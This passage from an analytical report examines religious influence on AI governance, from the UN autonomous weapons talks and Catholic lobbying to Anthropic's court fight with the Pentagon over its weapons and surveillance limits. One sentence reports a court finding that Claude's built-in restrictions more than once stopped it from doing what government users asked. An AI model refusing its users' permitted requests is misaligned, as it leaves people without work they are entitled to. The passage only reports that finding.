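The report contains a working description of lethal autonomous weapons, something the American delegate said had "long eluded us". It confirms that humanitarian law applies to these weapons and requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that armies comply with the law. It also lists measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

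To reach consensus, the experts removed language from the chair's draft of 5 June that, according to Ireland, had recognised that the weapons should be predictable, reliable and traceable, and had given a role to ethical perspectives. The Red Cross delegate regretted that the group had not kept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, despite broad support for one. Austria blamed the cuts on "a few delegations" that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

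The cuts affected some of the Holy See's main concerns. Its *General Exchange of Views* (2024), a statement to the expert group, welcomed the chair's draft as "a valuable foundation" and called for human dignity and ethics to be at the core of the work. Two years later, Panama, Cuba and Ireland complained that the ethical considerations had been removed. Traceability, which was also cut, would have helped to meet Leo's demand that people be able to reconstruct military decisions afterwards. Other delegations lost these points too, but the Holy See had focused especially on ethics.

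American policy is a more likely source for the words "control and human judgment" than the similar phrase "human control and judgement", which Monsignor Pacho had used for the Holy See in February. A 2012 Pentagon directive already required that weapons let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody at the September meeting mentioned "self-aware" control.

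In two other cases, the Holy See seems to have adopted other people's proposals. Spain recalled in September that many delegations had long wanted to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others, and the Holy See included such a scheme in its own paper in November. The UN Secretary-General recommended the 2026 deadline for a treaty, and the Holy See told a UN meeting that it "strongly welcomes" his recommendation. A government that accepted either proposal would not necessarily be following the Holy See.

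### Whom the delegates credited

More than 30 governments spoke in the two September sessions, but nobody in either transcript mentions Leo, the encyclical or the Holy See, and no Holy See delegate appears among the speakers. The encyclical had been out for over three months by then, and the Holy See's diplomats had brought it to other governments' attention. For instance, Holy See (2026), a statement delivered in New York on 19 June, quotes Leo on the need to examine how designers build an AI system as well as how people use it.

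Delegates did name other texts. In September, Austria, Panama, Cuba and the UN's disarmament chief all invoked a joint appeal by the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons. The two leaders first made the appeal in 2023 and renewed it on 25 August, two weeks before the meeting. They warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" and said the November conference offered the clearest path to binding rules, according to Fortune's *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

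The joint appeal makes a moral argument much like the pope's. But in the passages Fortune quotes, it supports that argument by citing the scientists and engineers who build the systems and "have themselves raised the alarm". The first version of the appeal also came out nearly three years before the encyclical.

Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had circulated a paper setting out the options for the next stage of the talks, and Belgium invited delegates to discuss it over lunch. Brazil, New Zealand, Ireland, Colombia and Panama referred to it in the two sessions. It was easier to cite because it took no side and because governments received it two months before they had to decide. By contrast, the Holy See's working paper appeared only a day before the conference was due to end.

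A few speakers came close to religious language. Austria called drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable weapons "a legal, ethical, and moral imperative". Cuba said that no algorithm could replace the legal and ethical obligations of states and individuals. This sounds a little like Leo's sentence about algorithms and war, but Cuba was talking about duties under humanitarian law and said it was keeping to its existing position.

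A country's religious history does not predict its position on an autonomous weapons treaty very well. Ireland, Mexico and the Philippines, which all have large Catholic populations, wanted negotiations to begin, but so did Norway, New Zealand, Sri Lanka and Bangladesh. Italy, which surrounds Vatican City, praised the experts' work and hoped for "effective multilateral governance" but did not ask for a binding treaty.

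These sessions show that many governments had already decided to ask for negotiations before Leo's October appeals and the Holy See's November paper. Because the sessions came first, they cannot show how delegates received the appeals or the paper.

### The decision of 21 November

At the review conference on 21 November, governments agreed to start developing international rules and gave experts two years to draw up a text, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules.

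| What the Holy See wanted | Where governments stood after the decision |
|---|---|
| An immediate moratorium | No halt while the experts write |
| A binding treaty | A text within two years, with its legal force undecided |
| A ban on systems that target people | Absent from the September report, but possible in the new text |
| Effective human control | "Control and human judgment" in the September report, exercised "directly or indirectly" by Italy's account |
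| Ethics and human dignity at the core | Ethical considerations absent from the September report |

The Holy See got the start on drafting that it had wanted since at least 2021, but no moratorium. That is a serious loss because armies can use the two years to buy the weapons that the text may restrict. If the experts produce a non-binding text, a country could endorse it and then ignore it without breaking any law.

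Singapore had explained in September that some governments hesitated over a binding treaty because it would hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use autonomous weapons stayed out. The Holy See would presumably answer that a treaty can stigmatise a weapon even among countries that do not join. The ban on anti-personnel landmines had some of this effect on the United States, which never joined but for years limited its own use of them. India, however, told the meeting that governments should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

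Two years is much closer to what the treaty's supporters wanted than to the American proposal, so pressure probably worked. The 47 states behind Brazil's statement and the African parties, for which Algeria spoke, together made up a majority of the CCW's members. Several of them had said in September that they would not accept another round of discussion without negotiations. They could also threaten to take the subject to another forum, which Russia, the United States, India and South Korea wanted to avoid. The Holy See could support that threat, but the threat worked because so many governments were behind it.

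Leo did bring the conference publicity. Two weeks before the talks, Constantin's *Pope Leo wants to disarm AI* (2026) told technology readers about his call for a ban. On the opening day, the summary of Euronews' *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026) named both him and the UN Secretary-General as urging stricter rules. Publicity can make blocking an agreement more embarrassing for a government, but the governments most opposed to binding rules still managed to leave the question open.

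### Campaigners, the Red Cross and national interests

The main rival explanation is the humanitarian campaign, which was active from the start. Human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, a UN expert on extrajudicial killings, called for national moratoriums on autonomous weapons. The Holy See spoke in Geneva on 14 November, and the next day governments agreed to hold their first talks on the weapons. The timing is weak evidence that the speech influenced them, because France had already proposed the talks and the campaign had been lobbying for them for months.

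The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a stronger claim to be heard than most campaigners because governments have given it a special role in humanitarian law, and it can offer them legal drafting as well as moral concern. Its *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an advocacy paper for the November conference, asks for negotiations on a new protocol. In September, the ICRC's delegate told governments that the expert group's task was "finished, concluded, finalised and done", and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument.

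The campaign does have some ties to the churches. PAX, one of its founding members, grew out of a merger between a Dutch council of churches for peace and the Dutch branch of the Catholic movement Pax Christi. Human Rights Watch, another founder, used the encyclical to argue for regulation, as did Soka Gakkai International. Both groups openly credited Leo, but they already agreed with him and have no vote in Geneva.

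National interests explain much of the disagreement between governments. Russia said in September that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States wanted more time to clarify how existing law applies. Both have the money and engineers to build such weapons. Palestine, by contrast, complained that armies develop and test them mainly on people in poorer parts of the world, including Palestinians, before marketing them as "battle-tested".

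Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker who uses the encyclical to argue for a treaty, gives a similar explanation. He notes that the United States, China and Russia accounted for just over half of world military spending in 2025, and that declarations from the Caribbean, Latin America and West Africa have all called for a treaty. Countries that expect to face these weapons without owning any have a good reason to restrict them, regardless of a pope's views.

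The General Assembly's votes also show no sign that religious appeals won over any states. Owuamanam reports that a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and by 164 to 6 a year later. The Holy See repeatedly asked for a treaty between the two votes. Both votes took place before the encyclical, so they can't show whether it had any effect.

The evidence may miss some influence. Diplomats seldom say who persuaded them, and the Vatican's ambassadors can talk privately to governments in most countries. An official who has read the encyclical may push harder for a treaty inside a ministry without quoting it. If a government that had opposed binding rules changed its position after a papal visit, that would be good evidence of such influence, especially if its military interests had stayed the same.

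The Holy See has acknowledged that the forums it works in are weak. Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026) reports the Holy See's judgment that states have largely sidelined the international bodies built after the Second World War to prevent catastrophe. If so, persuading every delegate in Geneva might change little, because national governments make the decisions that matter.

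### Lobbying the US Congress

On 2 June 2026, eight days after the Vatican published the encyclical, the Jesuit Conference of Canada and the United States sent congressional leaders a letter about its implications for AI policy (Desciak, 2026, *Jesuits to Congress*). The Jesuits run universities and schools across the United States, so many members of Congress have some connection with them.

In September, the US bishops set up a task force on AI and began meeting technology leaders and lawmakers (Christian, 2026, *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns*). On 16 September, more than a dozen bishops went to the Capitol to ask for safety guardrails on AI and protection for children online. They supported the Kids Online Safety Act (Scanlon, 2026, *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act*).

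In November Bishop Oscar Cantú of San José, whose diocese includes much of Silicon Valley, told his colleagues that the US Catholic bishops' AI task force, which he chairs, would help lobby for "clear guardrails on the development and use of AI". According to *US Catholic bishops' new AI task force urges regulation and worker protections* (Stanley, 2026), the task force will also monitor AI's effects on jobs and advocate for workers. A standing group can lobby the same senator repeatedly, unlike a single letter.

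It would be hard to credit the bishops with a result such as the passage of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to take reasonable care to protect minors from certain harms. Senators introduced the bill in 2022, parents whose children had died campaigned for it, and the Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in 2024, but the House did not vote on it. If Congress passes the bill now, the bishops will have joined a campaign that nearly succeeded without them. They could claim more credit if a reluctant House leader changed position after meeting them, or if the final text contained a protection that only they had requested.

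The bill also does little about the encyclical's other concerns. It covers platforms and children, so it would not require independent testing of powerful models or keep a person in charge of weapons. The bishops may still have chosen wisely, because members of both parties can support child safety, and starting with a winnable bill may make it easier to get another meeting with legislators.

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Some Christian family-policy groups opposed the clause, as did 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and the music industry. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and even senators who had defended it the day before voted against it. It is impossible to tell from such a lopsided vote which group persuaded them. Marsha Blackburn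 of Tennessee, who led the effort to remove the clause, argued that Congress should pass protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act before overriding state laws.

The churches' opponents kept trying after that defeat. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Seven months earlier, two evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, had written to him to warn against machines that nobody could control. Moore had advised Trump during his first term, so the letter had a better chance than most of reaching him. The order gave states less room to act on the warning themselves, but it does not show that Trump ignored it, since he could have taken it seriously and still wanted one national law.

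The Southern Baptists' ethics commission has the staff to lobby Congress, but the convention's 2023 resolution is too general for a senator to use in deciding how to vote on a particular bill. The Jesuits and bishops can cite an encyclical that calls for independent oversight and legal frameworks, which a legislator can at least compare with a draft bill.

Congressional efforts to restrict military AI have an older, secular source. In April 2023, members of both parties introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons without meaningful human control. The sponsors wanted to write into law the existing Pentagon policy that a human must take part in every such decision. They reached this position three years before the USCCB's background page, *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare*, which offers supporters a moral argument by quoting Leo's warning that AI makes conflict faster and "more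 impersonal".

### European laws

The European Union's treaties require it to maintain an "open, transparent and regular dialogue" with churches. COMECE, which represents the Catholic bishops of EU countries, took part in the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, before the Commission proposed the AI Act.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, interpret their output and stop them. Many religious institutions ask for something similar in their statements, but the European Commission's expert group had already put "human agency and oversight" first among its requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call. Since 1995, European law has restricted decisions made entirely by computer. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military or defence purposes, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons, the subject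 on which the Holy See has been most specific.

The Holy See is an observer in the Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries best known for its human rights court. It took part in negotiating the council's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and will legally bind the countries that ratify it. Article 7 protects human dignity and individual autonomy, and other articles require oversight and accountability.

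All of these articles serve aims that the Holy See shares with secular human rights lawyers. The council had protected dignity in its treaties for decades, and some of the governments negotiating the convention had their own reasons to want each clause. So although the Holy See had better access here than in almost any national parliament, none of the wording is clearly its own. The convention does not cover national defence.

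Italy looks like the most promising case of religious influence on a national AI law. In September 2025 it became the first EU country to pass a general law on AI. The Franciscan Paolo Benanti, who had advised Pope Francis on technology, had chaired a government commission on AI and the news media since January 2024. The law reserves decisions about medical treatment for doctors, and it reserves for judges the interpretation of the law, the assessment of facts and evidence, and the ruling itself. Vatican City's decree on AI, which took effect nine months before the Italian law passed, reserves almost exactly the same tasks for its own judges.

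But the Italian government included these clauses in the bill it sent to parliament in spring 2024, months before the Vatican issued its decree. If one text borrowed from the other, the Vatican probably borrowed from Italy. The Italian clause on doctors is also older than *Antiqua et Nova*'s ban on delegating treatment decisions. Benanti may have argued for such ideas in Rome while officials were drafting the bill, but his commission dealt with journalism, and doctors and judges had strong professional reasons to protect their decisions.

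### The address to Catholic legislators

On 21 August 2026 Pope Leo XIV spoke at the Vatican to the International Catholic Legislators Network, which had chosen AI and human dignity as the theme of its annual meeting. Leo XIV (2026), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*, told the legislators that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely". He wanted laws to protect users from exploitation, preserve privacy, make the use of new technologies transparent and strengthen democratic institutions.

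Leo also quoted the encyclical's call for independent oversight, which he said could operate at local, national and international levels. He added that no single ideology or interest should dictate the values built into AI systems. He warned that poorer countries could come to depend on richer ones for technology, and asked for policies that support marriage, families and parents.

Leo did not mention weapons in his address to the legislators, although governments would decide about them three months later and some of his listeners could have questioned their own ministers. He also did not name a bill or suggest wording for one. A pope has reasons to be careful here, because the legislators came from different parties and countries, and a specific proposal could have looked like interference in their politics.

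It is hard to tell whether Leo's address worked. A legislator who introduced a privacy bill afterward would be doing what he asked, but she might have planned the bill a year before. It would be easier to trace a request that every member ask their government, by the end of October, whether it would support a ban on weapons that target people. Parliaments usually publish such questions and the ministers' answers, so anyone could count how many members had asked and compare the answers with the governments' positions in Geneva.

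## Influence on AI companies

A company can change what it sells without a treaty or a parliamentary vote, so churches may find it easier to influence a company than a government. Religious people have tried to influence companies by asking them to sign a pledge, advising them, supporting one of them in court, and voting as shareholders. As with laws, it is hard to show that churches caused a change, because customers, employees and regulators often want the same things.

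### What the Rome Call's companies did afterwards

In January 2018, two years before its president signed the Rome Call, Microsoft published six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Call's six principles match them almost one for one. Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) reports that the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Italian government drafted the Call with companies including Microsoft and IBM. Microsoft therefore largely committed to principles it had already published, and the Vatican may have taken some of its list from the company.

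Facial recognition is a better test because the Call asks for new rules on it. On 8 June 2020, about three months after signing, IBM told the US Congress it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition software. On 11 June, Microsoft announced that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. But Amazon, which had not signed the Call, had announced a one-year pause on police use of its technology on 10 June. People were protesting against the police across the country after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd two weeks earlier. Since Amazon acted in the same week as the two signatories, the protests explain the timing much better than the Call does. IBM's withdrawal also had limits, since in 2023 it took a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British Home Office that included facial matching.

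Both companies continued to do military work after signing the Call. In March 2021, thirteen months after the signing, the US Army awarded Microsoft a contract worth up to $21.9 billion for headsets that show soldiers maps and other information. In 2022, Microsoft won a share of the Pentagon's main cloud computing contract, along with Amazon, Google and Oracle. IBM released an AI model for defence planning in October 2025. None of this work violated the Call, which has no clause on weapons.

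In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. The company's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The decision fits the Call's principle on privacy, but Smith based it on the company's own terms of service, and it also followed months of protests by employees.

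Companies also have a commercial reason to take part. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that clients increasingly want reassurance that AI will not violate norms on bias, discrimination or privacy. A pledge launched by the Vatican can help reassure them. IBM also supported the Vatican's outreach to universities, which helps spread the Call but doesn't change any product.

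The Call may have had effects that outsiders can't see. For example, a manager at IBM might have dropped a feature after a colleague quoted the principle on inclusion. Signatories could show such effects by publishing a list of products they changed or contracts they refused because of the Call.

### Advice from clergy and scholars

Advisers can reach a company before it decides how a product should behave. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, trains them using a "constitution", a document that describes the values and conduct it wants from them. According to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic’s A.I*, Brian Patrick Green, the technology ethicist who spoke at the World Council of Churches' webinar in February 2026, helped review the document, and a priest was also involved.

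The reviewers could have wide influence, since one sentence in the document about how to answer a grieving widow could affect more conversations than a parish priest has in a lifetime. But Anthropic chose the reviewers and decided which of their comments to accept, so the review only slightly addresses Leo XIV's objection, in no. 107 of his encyclical, to a few people choosing an AI's values. Measuring the reviewers' influence would require comparing the drafts from before and after their comments.

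The most visible contact was on 25 May 2026, when Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah spoke at the Vatican presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*. In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (2026), he said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under commercial and geopolitical pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He therefore wanted outside critics, "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". He also argued that deciding what character an AI model should have is a matter for religion, philosophy and society at large as well as for computer scientists.

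Olah asked the Church for help in sharing AI's gains with poor countries, imagining what a good life alongside AI would look like, and judging what AI models are. On the last point, he said his research team had found internal states that "functionally mirror" emotions such as joy and fear, and that he did not know what this meant. He did not mention autonomous weapons, although Anthropic's lawyers had argued a case about them in a Washington court six days earlier.

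In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah by name and accepted on the Church's behalf what he called an invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak". Neither man promised anything an outsider could later check.

The Church has also had quieter contact with other companies. Under Pope Francis, church leaders regularly met technology leaders for talks called the Minerva Dialogues, according to *To understand Pope Leo’s efforts on AI, look at the man*, a New York Times report republished in Malaysia's The Star. People from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also took part in the assembly that produced the Rome Declaration in July 2026. These meetings show that the Church has access to the people who build AI, but not that any company changed a product because of them.

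Such meetings may still affect how developers think. Meghan Sullivan, who directs an ethics institute at the University of Notre Dame, told the newspaper that she often hears the view in Silicon Valley that only a few hundred people matter now, those who build the most advanced models and the politicians who can regulate them. She considers the encyclical a direct rebuttal. It would be worthwhile if a developer who held that view began to ask people in Manila or Nairobi how a model affected them, though this change might never appear in a company policy.

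### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a company could keep limits that many churches support. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They allowed many other military uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

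In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits.

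Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to apply the label and barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had based its designations on two different laws. It asked a federal district court in California to overturn one designation, along with the presidential order and Hegseth's directive, and asked the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) to overturn the other designation.

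### The brief by fourteen Catholic scholars

Four days later, fourteen Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed an amicus brief in California, offering the court their arguments as outsiders to the case. OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown* reports that they called Anthropic "a responsible and moral corporate citizen". In The Catholic University of America's *Autonomous Weapons vs. Moral Agents*, moral theologian Charles Camosy explains that he had contacted colleagues to see whether they agreed about autonomous weapons. He and three others, including Green, wrote the substance of the brief.

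The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed their argument in Washington on 16 March. They signed as individuals, did not claim to speak for the Church, and wrote that they had no general partiality to Anthropic. Like the Holy See, they argue that only a human can judge proportionality and decide who may be attacked. These judgments require practical wisdom about a particular situation, which is more than "mere pattern matching". Because just war theory requires such judgments, they argue, an autonomous weapon can't meet the theory's conditions for fighting justly, however well it works.

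The scholars would have to insist on a new judgment for each use of force to answer the objection that an officer can make this judgment in advance by launching a weapon in a suitable place. *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*, a column in the Catholic newspaper The Boston Pilot, grants that supporters of these weapons give reasoned arguments, including that the weapons might prevent a massacre like the one American soldiers committed at My Lai in Vietnam.

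The scholars object to mass surveillance on grounds of privacy and subsidiarity. They argue that private communication serves human relationships, so a government that collects it in bulk treats people as sources of data. They also object that mass surveillance gives a distant central authority the power to judge people whose circumstances local police and communities know better. The scholars accept that privacy is not an absolute right, so their argument does not rule out watching a particular suspect.

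Ten weeks later, Leo called just war theory "outdated". This was awkward for the brief, although the scholars had relied only on the theory's rules on how to fight.

Camosy also argues more broadly that a producer keeps some moral responsibility for how people use its product after a sale, which would matter to other companies. His example is a Catholic hospital whose pharmacy stocks contraceptive pills for medical purposes and must make sure that patients do not use them as birth control. The comparison supports Anthropic's right to set conditions, but it also shows how demanding such responsibility could be. A pharmacist can ask why a doctor prescribed a pill, but Anthropic cannot see the military's requests to Claude and so has no direct way to discover whether anyone has broken its terms.

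### The government's case and the courts

The government's main argument is that elected leaders should decide how a country fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, grants in its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

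A statement in the California case makes the worry about a veto more concrete. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, stated that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on the company answering a call. Leo's warning about a few people choosing the values of AI also applies to executives who choose the limits on a weapon, even when the pope agrees with those limits.

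But refusing to sell something is different from controlling what the buyer does with it. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, accepted that the Pentagon was free to switch. The legal dispute was about the punishment that followed, which went well beyond cancelling a contract.

Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of interfering in how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

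The two courts later reached opposite conclusions about the government's conduct. In a 27 August order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. The Pentagon had feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the evidence showed that the company had no access to a model once the military had installed it.

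On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Restrictions built into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Katsas also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

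Nobody fully understands how these models work, a problem that worries the Vatican and that the D.C. Circuit's judges also discussed. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The scholars would take this as a reason to keep the model away from decisions to kill, while the government took it as a reason to distrust the supplier. Lin had an answer to the government's argument, since the Pentagon conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model.

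On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November. The designation upheld in September bars the military and its contractors from using Claude.

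The scholars' brief probably had little effect on these rulings. Camosy and his colleagues left the legal arguments to others, and the judges had to decide questions of procurement law, free speech and fair procedure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former judges, retired military leaders, civil liberties groups and employees of OpenAI and Google. When Lin found that the government's measures would discourage public debate, she cited AI workers and trade associations, who could describe the effect on themselves.

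### Reliability and human agency

Anthropic's two limits do not appear to have come from religious teaching. They were in the company's terms for military users long before the scholars' brief or the encyclical. The Holy See had opposed autonomous weapons since 2013, so Anthropic's staff could have known its arguments, but Amodei gave different reasons.

He justified the limit on weapons in his statement of 26 February by arguing that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons" and could endanger both soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered pieces of harmless data into a picture of anyone's life, and that the law has not caught up. Anthropic also told the California court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so its reasons were not purely technical, though it did not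 present those values as religious.

The scholars were open about the difference. They described their position on weapons as "more strident" than Anthropic's because it rests on human agency, the principle that a person must make the decision to kill. According to OSV News, they would reject autonomous weapons "even if shown to be perfectly reliable". The two positions lead to the same answer now but would separate as the technology improved:

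| Use of Claude | Anthropic's stated reasons | The scholars' reasons |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon that often mistakes civilians for soldiers | Refuse | Refuse |
| An autonomous weapon that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers do | The objection about reliability disappears | Refuse |
| Target suggestions that an officer approves or rejects | Outside the limit | Acceptable only if the officer really judges each one |
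| Mass surveillance of Americans | Refuse | Refuse |
| Mass surveillance of people in other countries | Outside the limit | Hard to justify, because foreigners have the same dignity |

From a Catholic point of view, the last row shows a gap in the limits. Anthropic's limit protects Americans, and Amodei supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. The scholars wrote about domestic surveillance because the case concerned it, but their argument rests on the dignity of every human being, regardless of citizenship.

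Anthropic and the World Council of Churches differ on AI target suggestions. In June 2026 the council signed a statement calling for a halt to the use of AI in military targeting, even with a human in the loop. Anthropic never offered to halt such use. It objected to weapons that act without a person, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to the use of its tools in a military operation that one of its executives had asked about.

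Reliability is a weaker long-term basis for a limit, because Anthropic's engineers are working to make Claude more reliable. In the short term, it has the advantage of appealing to generals who do not share Catholic beliefs about moral agency, since they also do not want a weapon that shoots the wrong people and can test whether it will. Green told Crux that Anthropic has not ruled out autonomous weapons in the future, while the Catholic Church rejects them completely. He thinks they may eventually disagree, but "for now our visions align, so we should make common cause".

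### Religious investors

Shareholders can ask a company's management questions it would prefer not to answer. In the United States, an investor who has held enough shares for long enough can usually propose a resolution for a vote at the annual meeting. Most of these resolutions are advisory, so the board can ignore one even if it passes. Orders of Catholic nuns, Protestant pension funds and other religious investors have proposed such resolutions for decades, often through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility.

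In May 2019, Amazon shareholders voted on a resolution about government surveillance, rather than weapons, from the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, an order of nuns in New York State. It asked Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to government agencies unless the board found that the software did not contribute to human rights violations. The resolution received 2.4% of the vote. Shareholders gave far more support, 27.5%, to another investor's proposal, which asked for an independent study of the software's effect on privacy and civil rights but not for a halt to sales.

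A year later Amazon paused police use of the software, and in 2021 it extended the pause indefinitely. The nuns had asked for something similar beforehand, so they are more likely than the Rome Call to have influenced the use of facial recognition. But the American Civil Liberties Union had been campaigning against the software since 2018, some Amazon employees had protested, and the pause came during the demonstrations over George Floyd's death. At most, the nuns made Amazon readier to give in to this other pressure.

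The ownership of some AI companies makes them much harder for religious investors to influence. At Google's parent company, Alphabet, two founders hold special shares with ten votes each, which give them about half of all votes. A religious investor could persuade almost every other shareholder to support a resolution on military AI and still lose. Anthropic was privately owned when its dispute with the Pentagon began, so the public could not buy its shares.

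Religious investors also supported Anthropic. In April 2026 the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility joined a group of investors and businesses in a brief on the company's side, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This was unusual for the organisation, which is better known for challenging companies.

Anthropic has since submitted a confidential draft of the filing it needs to sell shares to the public. A listing would let religious investors propose that the company report annually on how it enforces its limits. It would also bring in shareholders who care mainly about profit. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, and the owners of a listed company might be less willing to take that risk.

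### Companies that loosened their limits

Other companies moved in the opposite direction. In 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the promise from its AI principles on 4 February 2025. Two senior executives explained the change by saying that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together to support national security.

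The Vatican published *Antiqua et Nova*, which appeals against autonomous weapons, exactly a week before Google's change. The note did not stop the change, but Google had almost certainly been preparing it for more than a week, so the timing does not show that Google considered the note and rejected it. By the end of 2025 the Pentagon was offering Google's Gemini to its staff through GenAI.mil, where it also wanted to offer Claude.

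OpenAI dropped its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024. On the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the agreement was said to include a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff.

Pentagon purchasing rules help explain the trend. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include permission for "any lawful use". A company that wants the military as a customer must accept this or hope for an exception. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal may therefore change who supplies an autonomous weapon's software but not whether the weapon exists. To keep the weapon from being built, churches would have to persuade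 all the capable suppliers at once, or persuade the government to forbid this use of AI.

If the other suppliers are less capable, a refusal can still help until one of them catches up, because the military has to wait or accept a worse product. According to Crux, the Pentagon had acknowledged that removing Claude from its systems would take months.

### Borrowed moral standing

Critics can fairly ask whether companies gain more from these contacts than churches do. A photograph of an executive with the pope can make a company look trustworthy to customers and politicians, even if it has promised nothing. Anthropic was the only AI company with a speaker at the encyclical's presentation, so its competitors had no similar opportunity to be seen with Leo that day. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah’s remarks at Pope Leo’s event for encyclical* (2026) commented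 that it was unclear why only Anthropic was represented.

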